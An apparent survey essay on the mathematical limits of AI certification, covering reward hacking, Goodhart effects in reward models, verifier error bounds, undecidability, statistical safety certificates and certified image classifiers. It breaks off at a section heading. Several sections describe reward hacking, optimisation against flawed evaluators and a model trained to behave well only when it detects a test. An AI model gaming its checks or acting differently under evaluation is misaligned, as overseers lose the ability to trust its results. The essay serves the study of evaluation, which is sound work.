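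A pass/fail certificate is a proxy that takes the values 1 and 0. Suppose the true reward is 1 for intended behaviour and 0 otherwise. Over a fixed list of systems, the pair is hackable exactly when some certified system is unintended (C \ I is non-empty) and some intended system is uncertified (I \ C is non-empty). A conservative specification makes C \ I empty, so the pair is unhackable. The pair in the 1,000-candidate example is also unhackable, because every intended system passes. The definition counts only strict improvements in the proxy, and replacing an intended certified system with an unintended certified one leaves the proxy unchanged. A certificate can therefore be unhackable even though most of the systems it certifies are unintended.

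The definition is also too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts any policy that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, even if no training process would find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change, but such a policy would still count. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and others built imperfect proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

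### Heavy-tailed errors

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Since the reward model has errors, they also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting policy π₀. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x of the new policy π.

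*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. It shows that a KL-divergence penalty can fail if the error makes U heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

The proof constructs a bad policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but gives outputs scoring above t a higher total probability, c/t. Because these outputs score above t, the average score rises by about c or more. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly (c/t) log((c/t)/P(U > t)), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

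Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme output 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 100,000, these figures fall to 0.01% and about 0.002. If P(U > t) were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 at any large t. So if U is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while its true utility stays about where it started.

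Kwa and colleagues also analyse a rule that accepts only outputs with a score of at least t, which is closer to certification. They assume that X and V are independent. If the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V, the average V among accepted outputs approaches the ordinary average as t rises, so an extremely strict threshold does about as well as choosing outputs at random. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V among accepted outputs grows without bound as t rises.

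The second result depends on V and the error being independent. In a counterexample from the paper, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of V, but the average V among accepted outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises, because mediocre outputs with large errors reach a high threshold more often than excellent outputs with no error.

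A pass/fail certificate used as a reward is bounded, so no policy can get an unlimited score from a few rare outputs. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But heavy tails can still matter if the verifier compares an unbounded score with a threshold, or if the developer maximises an unbounded quantity, such as profit, subject to the certificate. If the developer clips profit to a fixed range, a trading agent has no incentive to take account of huge losses.

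Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so a heavier tail may exist.

This finding does not explain an earlier result from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which optimised policies against proxy reward models and tracked a "gold" score that stood in for true utility. The gold score eventually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on utility, so that outputs with a large error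 in their favour also tend to be worse. They acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails.

Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) now lists rewritten tests and tampered tools among the known forms of reward hacking. The curves are still good evidence that the true score can fall while the proxy rises, but developers can't use them to predict when a current model will reach that point.

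El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the goal and the proxy correlate among the top scorers. They found only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed, but a negative correlation when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. They are right that developers can't calculate the tail of an error they can't define. But not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is thick, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

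### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can also mislead without heavy tails, because training changes which cases matter. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study regret, which is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best policy. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. But no single error level is low enough for every data distribution, so a reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret.

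Suppose a policy makes a one-step choice by picking the action with the highest learned reward, and that this reward has an average absolute error of δ on data in which the rarest action has probability m. The error on any single action is then at most δ/m, because a larger one would push the average above δ. In the worst case, the learned reward is too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one, by at most δ/m each, so the regret is at most 2δ/m.

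If the average error δ is 0.01 and the rarest action has probability m = 0.001, the error on that action could be as large as 10. An evaluator who samples from the data will hardly notice, because the action appears once in a thousand cases, but an optimiser that finds it will choose it every time. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.2 would require an average error of 0.0001 or less. The bound gives no guarantee for actions that never appear in the data.

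Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the same problem in driving. They compare two models that learn to imitate human drivers. One predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better but responds worse to rare hazards. It gets the better average score because hazards are so rare, even though it is catastrophically less safe. They propose judging a model against many separate requirements, each with its own data and threshold.

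### Staying near a reference policy

The failures described so far occur when a policy moves into cases where the proxy is wrong. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out.

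Such a proxy does come with a guarantee for policies that stay close enough to the base. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between them, with r greater than 0. Then:

1. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
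2. A new policy changes how often each state and action occurs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared relative change in these frequencies, weighted by the old ones.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the new policy can't shift the average of the remainder by more than √χ².
4. The gain in true reward is therefore at least (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. With χ² = 4, the subtracted term is 0.87, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain, though the policy may still be better than the base.

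The choice of distance measure affects which policies a limit rules out. In the heavy-tailed example, at t = 1,000, the bad policy has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000, so a limit on χ² would rule it out. The effect of a penalty also depends on what it applies to. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on the choice of actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each state.

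The result guarantees only that the new policy does better than the base policy, which may itself fall well short of what the designers want. Someone also has to measure the correlation, which requires some access to the true reward under the base policy. A system that does something nobody has done before may have no suitable base policy.

### A bound on the verifier's error

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give a bound that applies directly to verifiers. Let V be the distribution of outcomes as the verifier reports them, and V* the distribution of the true outcomes. A policy maximises the expected value of a reward R under V, although the designers care about its expected value under V*. Assume that R always lies between −C and C, and that the KL divergence of V from V* is at most ε. The derivation has three steps:

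1. The verified and true expected rewards differ by the sum of R(x)(V(x) − V*(x)) over all outcomes x. Since R never exceeds C in size, the difference is at most C times the sum of |V(x) − V*(x)|.
2. That sum is twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that V and V* give to any event.
3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(ε/2). The difference is therefore at most 2C√(ε/2), which equals C√(2ε).

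The true expected reward is thus at least the verified reward minus C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, so a verified reward of 0.9 guarantees a true reward of at least 0.7. If the reward can't be negative, as with a pass/fail check, the range is half as wide and the loss is at most 0.1. Halving the maximum loss requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value, because of the square root.

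The bound is correct whenever its assumptions hold, but ε depends on which outputs the policy produces as well as on the verifier. Before the search, the verifier accepts 10.9% of the 1,000 candidates, and 10% of the 1,000 are as intended. Comparing these two rates gives an ε of about 0.0004. Among the 109 certified systems, the verifier accepts all of them and 92% are as intended. This makes ε equal to ln(109/100), or about 0.09, and the pass/fail version of the bound guarantees that at least 79% are as intended. Among the 550 systems certified after the search, ε is ln(550/100), or about 1.7, and the same bound guarantees only that at least 8% are as intended.

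Optimisation tends to increase ε. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, and that strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. If a policy produces only outputs that the verifier wrongly marks as correct, ε is infinite. Ding and Wang recognise part of this problem. They say that ε is the main limit on further training against a verifier, and that improved verifiers help by lowering ε faster than the model overfits to the proxy.

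Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe an exception, in which the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success. The criterion and the goal are then the same, so no amount of search can make them diverge. For other tasks, a value of ε estimated before training doesn't carry over to the trained policy. To use the bound, an evaluator would have to re-estimate ε on that policy's outputs, using a source of truth other than the verifier.

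## Mathematical limits on what a check can establish

The previous section dealt with searches for systems that pass a check. The check itself also has mathematical limits, which apply even if nobody optimises against it. The theory of computation limits what a procedure can decide about programs, and statistics limits what a sample can show.

### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking a network

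In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same is true of any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided some programs have it and others lack it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains how this applies to safety. Adding an unsafe action after the last line of any harmless program creates a new program that is unsafe exactly when the original one stops. A procedure that recognised every unsafe program would therefore also solve Turing's halting problem.

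*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

Alfonseca and others concluded that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent system. CSER's main objection is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers can write much larger programs that are easy to check. Alfonseca and others had assumed that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, but CSER answers that designers could build one that doesn't. That answer was easier to defend in 2021 than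 it is now, because many AI agents now write and run their own code, and designers would have to restrict which programs such an agent may run.

A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have limited context windows and finite precision. The difficulty with networks is the amount of computation needed to check them. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If we know which units are passing on their input, the network is a linear function and a linear property is easy to check. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 on/off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

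Solvers can rule out most patterns without examining them one by one, but not always. Katz and others proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that checking safety remains about as hard even if the specification tolerates some error, and concludes that a safety-critical AI system is a logical impossibility. This doesn't follow, because a hardness result of this kind means that any fast algorithm will fail on some systems. It doesn't show that the system an engineer has built is one of them, and the engineer can choose a design that is easier for the solver to check.

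### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time) at once. The "semantic barrier" is the hardness just described, which prevents a sound and complete procedure from being tractable. The "statistical barrier" is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so a sound one must reject some aligned systems.

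Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the possible inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that interval can't tell them apart.

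Agarwal then derives a minimum size for the gap in coverage after n queries:

1. The n queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more.
2. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that interval.
3. All classifiers with thresholds inside the interval give the same answers to the queries, though only those below the boundary are aligned.
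4. A sound verifier has to reject them all. It therefore rejects aligned classifiers across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

With nine evenly spaced queries from 0.1 to 0.9 and a boundary at 0.05, this range is 0.05 wide. It includes every aligned classifier.

The derivation sets the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries, but in the example the verifier can know from the start that the boundary is 0.05. A single query at 0.05 returns 1 if the classifier's threshold is below 0.05 and 0 if it is 0.05 or above, so the verifier can certify every aligned classifier except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05.

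The verifier can also choose each query based on earlier answers. By halving the remaining range nine times, it can locate the threshold to within 1/512. It then rejects aligned classifiers across a range at most 0.002 wide, wherever the boundary is. Agarwal's lower bound therefore holds only for queries fixed in advance.

A verifier that can read θ doesn't need any queries. It only has to compare θ with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this family of classifiers. Agarwal's definition allows this, because the verifier receives the system itself. But the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verdict depends only on the system's answers to queries.

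Agarwal's experiment uses a small network with two inputs, 32 ReLU units and one output. The output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier uses the network's weights to calculate the lowest output that could result from a range of inputs. It certified a box covering 49% of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs, but could not certify boxes covering 64% or more.

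Agarwal presents the uncertified remainder as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts. A simpler explanation is that the verifier's bounds loosen as the box grows. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property throughout the region, in which case withholding the certificate was correct. An exact check would be easy here, because the network's 32 units divide the two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each.

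The trilemma doesn't depend on the statistical barrier. If P ≠ NP, the hardness of verifying ReLU networks is enough to show that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable. But the trilemma applies only to classes of systems broad enough to include the hard cases. The class of threshold classifiers doesn't include them, and developers can try to build AI systems within a class that also excludes them.

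Agarwal also describes what remains possible when a developer gives up one of the three properties:

- Without tractability, solvers can give sound and complete answers about linear properties of moderate-sized networks, though they may take exponentially long.
- Without completeness, a verifier can quickly certify behaviour over a limited region of inputs. Someone still has to show that the region covers what the system will meet in use.
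- Without soundness, evaluators can use statistical tests, which sometimes certify a bad system. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluations in this group.

### Theorems that assume a specification

Agarwal assumes that alignment is a mathematically defined score. The theorems are about whether a verifier can identify the systems that reach the required score, so they don't address specification error. Even a verifier with all three properties (C = S, in the earlier notation) could certify systems outside I, the set of systems that behave as intended.

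*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) treats the truth about a concept such as harm as a random variable O, whose entropy H(O) measures how uncertain it is. In this model, the information that a specification carries about O is strictly less than H(O), so the specification does not fully determine the truth about the concept.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, by which processing data can't add information about where the data came from, and from the assumption that harm is "external" to the specification. The inequality alone shows only that the specification carries at most H(O) of information about harm. Proving that it carries strictly less requires assuming that some uncertainty about harm remains once the specification is known, which is very close to the conclusion. That assumption is plausible for harm, though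 it would be false for the sum of two 8-bit numbers, which a specification can determine completely. So the theorem restates the worry about incomplete specifications in exact terms, but gives little new reason to believe it.

### Safe programs that no rulebook certifies

Two further results from 2026 concern incompleteness. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. It has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

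Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden action. A violation can be shown by stating the step at which the action occurs. But no system of evidence can establish compliance for every compliant program, because that would again solve the halting problem. If the rule is instead that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no system of evidence can cover either all the compliant programs or all the violations.

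Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would perform the forbidden action, and the rulebook would be unsound. Since the rulebook is sound, no certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program consists of the rulebook's checker plus a short wrapper, so a checker of n bits fails to certify a safe program of about n bits.

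A time limit makes a correct check possible, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is right about every program must sometimes take nearly that long, because otherwise a program could work out what the gatekeeper would decide about it and do the opposite before time ran out.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of them unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps missed none. The AI that writes the programs might be an adversary, but it gains little from a safe program that the gatekeeper refuses to run. It has more to gain if the gatekeeper saves time with a quick check that sometimes approves unsafe programs.

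The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can do its job if some checkable set contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to an operating system kernel, works this way. It admits only programs that it can prove safe, so programmers have to rewrite any safe program that it rejects. Pérez-Acle also advises designers to write requirements that a visible act can satisfy, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. Such a requirement is easier to certify than "never open the safe", but it may be a worse proxy for what designers want, because a program can publish the attestation and then open the safe.

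Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead measures difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. Here x records one input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy, and P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory and any sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through the theory's proofs and output the first such x, which would contradict K(x) > n.

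Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. But Gregory Chaitin had already shown that a theory can't prove K(x) > n, meaning that the complexity of x exceeds n, when n is large. It therefore can't prove that x is both compliant and that complex, whatever the policy is. A verifier only has to prove P(x), meaning that x complies. For example, if the policy is that a record must begin with a 0, half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. Some of these strings are extremely complex, but a verifier can certify every one by reading its first digit. Hasan's practical advice to require a separate proof for each output is reasonable, but the theorem adds little support for it.

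These results mostly limit completeness. They show that some systems meet the specification but remain uncertified (S \ C). A sound verifier's incompleteness doesn't directly add systems to C \ I, the set of certified systems that do the wrong thing. But it could add them indirectly if a developer who can't certify a good system switches to a weaker specification or an unsound check.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

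Statistical certificates give up certainty in return for claims about systems that nobody can verify exactly. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials and records no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. (This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided bounds used earlier.)

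The bound applies to failures the scorer records. If the scorer catches only one real violation in five and raises no false alarms, a recorded rate of 0.1% corresponds to a real rate of 0.5%, so the same 3,000 clean trials show only that real violations occur at most about 0.5% of the time.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general relation between the true failure rate, R, and the proportion of answers that an AI judge flags. If the judge flags a proportion t of real failures and a proportion f of good answers, it will flag a proportion f + (t − f)R of all answers. With t = 0.2 and f = 0, the true failure rate is five times the flagged proportion, as above.

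False alarms cause a different problem. If t is 20% and f is 2%, the judge flags 2% of the answers from a perfect system and 2.9% of the answers from a system that fails 5% of the time. The evaluator then has to detect a difference of 0.9 percentage points, which takes a large sample and precise knowledge of f.

Someone also has to measure t, the share of failures the judge flags, and f, the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from a small set of answers labelled by people, then make the passing score stricter to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose the system may fail at most 25% of the time. People label 100 answers, 25 of which are failures, and the estimates are t = 90% and f = 10%. The judge then labels 10,000 further answers. Under their formula, the system passes at 95% confidence only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of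 these, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

Even unlimited judge labels would leave that figure at about 19%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. A test using only the human labels would require a failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels add very little here.

Suppose the estimate that the scorer catches one violation in five comes from a test in which it caught 10 of 50 known violations. Its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 10%, which would raise the bound on real violations from 0.5% to 1%. The catch rate can also fall if a developer trains the system against the scorer, because the violations that remain will tend to be ones the scorer misses, for the Goodhart reasons already discussed. If it fell to 2%, the same clean record of 3,000 trials would give a bound of 5%.

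This method is impractical for very rare failures, because bounding a failure rate at one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists estimating such low probabilities as an open problem. Regulators also haven't settled which rate to aim for. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework and the Council of Europe's convention all require evidence of safety without defining acceptable risk as a number.

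### From the sample to real use

Every bound of this kind holds only for the distribution the trials came from. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the correction for a different distribution. If the total variation distance between the distributions of test cases and cases in use is at most τ, the failure rates differ by at most τ. With τ = 2%, a bound of 0.5% on real violations in testing becomes 2.5% in use. The certificate doesn't include τ, and estimating it may require a large separate sample.

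The correction is less useful for small groups. Suppose 1% of the test cases concern children. A distance of 2% would allow every real case involving children to differ from the tested ones, so the certificate would guarantee nothing about them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose drawing the requirements themselves at random, testing each one on fresh examples, and accepting a system only if it passes them all. If the system badly violated 1% of the requirements, an evaluator would need about 300 independent draws for a 95% chance of picking at least one of those, and more if the examples sometimes failed to reveal the violation. Passing therefore supports a claim about untested requirements, as long as they belong to the population that the evaluator sampled. An evaluator who draws from the list used in training will never pick a requirement that nobody wrote down.

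### Certificates based on learned evaluators

The calculation for 3,000 trials also assumes that the trials are independent. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, analyses methods that train a system subject to probabilistic safety constraints. It finds that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that violate the certificate's assumptions. A system may then appear certified while breaking the constraints.

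Suppose a system commits a certain kind of violation in 5% of its answers, and an evaluator labels 3,000 of them. One training run in ten produces an evaluator that cannot detect this violation and so marks all 3,000 answers as clean. The errors share one cause, the training run, so the labels amount to a single observation on this question. The system has a 10% chance of receiving a certificate that should go to a system this bad at most 5% of the time. Collecting 3 million labels from the same evaluator would not reduce that chance.

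A companion paper, *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment*, finds a similar problem in training data that mixes human judgements with AI feedback. The difference between the AI feedback and the truth undermines the usual guarantees.

Both papers derive sufficient conditions for recovering a valid certificate. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which studies when one dataset can stand in for another, gives one such condition. The developer must finish building the proxy, fitting the model and choosing the decision threshold before looking at any results from the final audit. The audit sample must be drawn independently from the target distribution, and the developer must not use it to choose the requirements. A sample used to tune the proxy counts as development data and can't also support the final claim.

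In the example, the evaluator could freeze the system and the learned judge, draw fresh answers and have people label them. Errors in the human labels would be independent of the judge's blind spot, so the labels would reveal it if the sample included enough violations. The evaluator could then use Feng and colleagues' method to correct the judge's labels for its measured error rates. People can share blind spots too, so this procedure makes the statistics valid only relative to what the human reviewers count as a violation.

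### Systems that can tell tests from use

Even with perfect labels and independent trials, a system may behave differently because someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro proves a theorem about this under three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on signals correlated with testing, such as the format of the prompts.
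3. Two hypotheses about the system's aims predict the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

The two hypotheses then give the same probability to every possible set of test results, so they are equivalent in the sense introduced earlier, and we can't use the test to determine which is true.

The result depends mainly on the third assumption and would hold without the second. But the second explains why the third is realistic even for a large and varied test. If the system can recognise the test, an evaluator who adds more cases of the same type will learn nothing about what the system does elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls the result a conditional limit, and doesn't claim that behavioural testing is uninformative or that any particular system is deceptive.

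A simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent has to cross a grid with patches of lava, and guardrails are always visible in the test layouts. One version of the agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A standard 95% bound from the test runs would put the second version's failure rate below 0.02%, but that bound is valid only for layouts with guardrails.

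Santos-Grueiro also aimed to show, using Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B, that a real language model can comply perfectly under a fixed test while following a different policy outside it. When explicit signals identified the setting, the model behaved as intended on every unseen prompt in both settings. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the signals, the model behaved as intended in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs were not in a valid form. The demonstration establishes that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The poor result with paraphrased signals suggests that this model depended heavily on their exact wording.

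The theorem applies even when a system has no intention to deceive. A system may have learned to rely on a feature that happens to be more common in tests, and its test results would look the same as those of a system deliberately hiding something.

Evaluators can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between testing and real use by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the system's observations give about which setting it is in. If I = 0, the system can't tell the settings apart and must behave the same way in both. If I = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Protecting a certificate with a bound of 0.1% would mean keeping the difference below 0.1 points, which requires a value of I below 0.0000005. Even if evaluators find no signal that distinguishes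 the settings, the system may still be able to find one.

Researchers with access to more than a model's behaviour could separate hypotheses that agree on every test. By inspecting the model's internal representations, they might find that it detects test conditions and trace how this affects its answers. A verifier that reads the weights can also establish something about every input in a region, including inputs that no test would try, as Agarwal's experiment did on a small scale. But Santos-Grueiro notes that showing that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment, and not to a superficial heuristic, is still an open problem. Researchers can tell which hypothesis is true of a threshold classifier by reading its parameter, because they know what the parameter means, but nobody knows which combination of a language model's billions of weights would show that it behaves differently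 under test.

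## Experiments on certified image classifiers

Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Many defences worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones, so researchers began to compute certificates that rule out every attack of a given kind. People can look at the images a certificate covers and say what they show, so researchers can compare the certified behaviour directly with the intended behaviour.

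### Pixel distance as a proxy for meaning

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same class to every image within a distance ε of a particular image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the distance may be the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ greatly. If every pixel in a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.4, the per-pixel distance is 0.4 and the Euclidean distance is 11.2.

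One certification method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 9 for "3" and 6 for the runner-up, "5", and the gap between any two scores can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance. The image must change by a distance of at least 1.5 to close the 3-point gap, so the network answers "3" for every image closer than that. Other certifiers propagate ranges of values through the network, or classify many noisy copies of the image and take a vote. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same within a chosen distance.

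Distance in pixel values is a proxy for change in what an image means to a person. Designers want the classifier to keep its answer when the meaning stays the same and to change it when the meaning changes. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust but useless.

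They also give a more realistic example, a network that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If a digit is purely black and white, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can affect this network's answer. But if someone fades one stroke of the digit to 0.6 and draws a new stroke at 0.4, a person sees two strokes of similar brightness, while the network classifies the same black-and-white picture as before.

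### Digits that changed class inside the certified region

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often a real certificate fails in this way. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network that Zhang and others had certified. For at least 87% of the test images, the network gives the right digit and provably gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

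The researchers tried to alter images within the bound so that people would read a different digit. They used an automatic procedure on 100 test images. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find one close to the original, then moved the original's pixels towards it as far as the bound allowed. One researcher also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

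Forty people then each labelled 100 images of digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit. All the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Largest change per pixel | Alteration | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
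| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The certified network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images at 0.4, but it agreed with the human labels on only about 60% of them (the paper gives 60% in one place and 63% in another). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing among ten digits.

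The certificate itself guarantees these errors. Suppose the network correctly classifies a 3 and has a certificate for changes of up to 0.4. If someone turns the image into a 5 within that bound, the proof guarantees that the network will still answer "3". Whenever a certified region contains two different digits, the network is wrong about at least one of them. These are purely specification errors, because the certified property requires the same answer throughout the region.

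The figures also allow a rough estimate of how common the problem is. If the network is correct and certified on 87% of images, and 88% of images have an alteration within the bound that produces a new digit, then at least 75% are in both groups. For each of these, the certificate guarantees that the network gives the altered image its original label, which is now wrong. The 88% comes from only 50 images, and it may be too low because a more skilful editor might have succeeded with some of the rest.

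An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit at a bound of 0.4. Five networks designed to resist small changes agreed with people on between 8% and 27% of them. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against progressively larger changes, and agreement with people fell as the changes grew. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so choosing a smaller bound reduces the problem but does not remove it.

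### Why ordinary test images didn't reveal the errors

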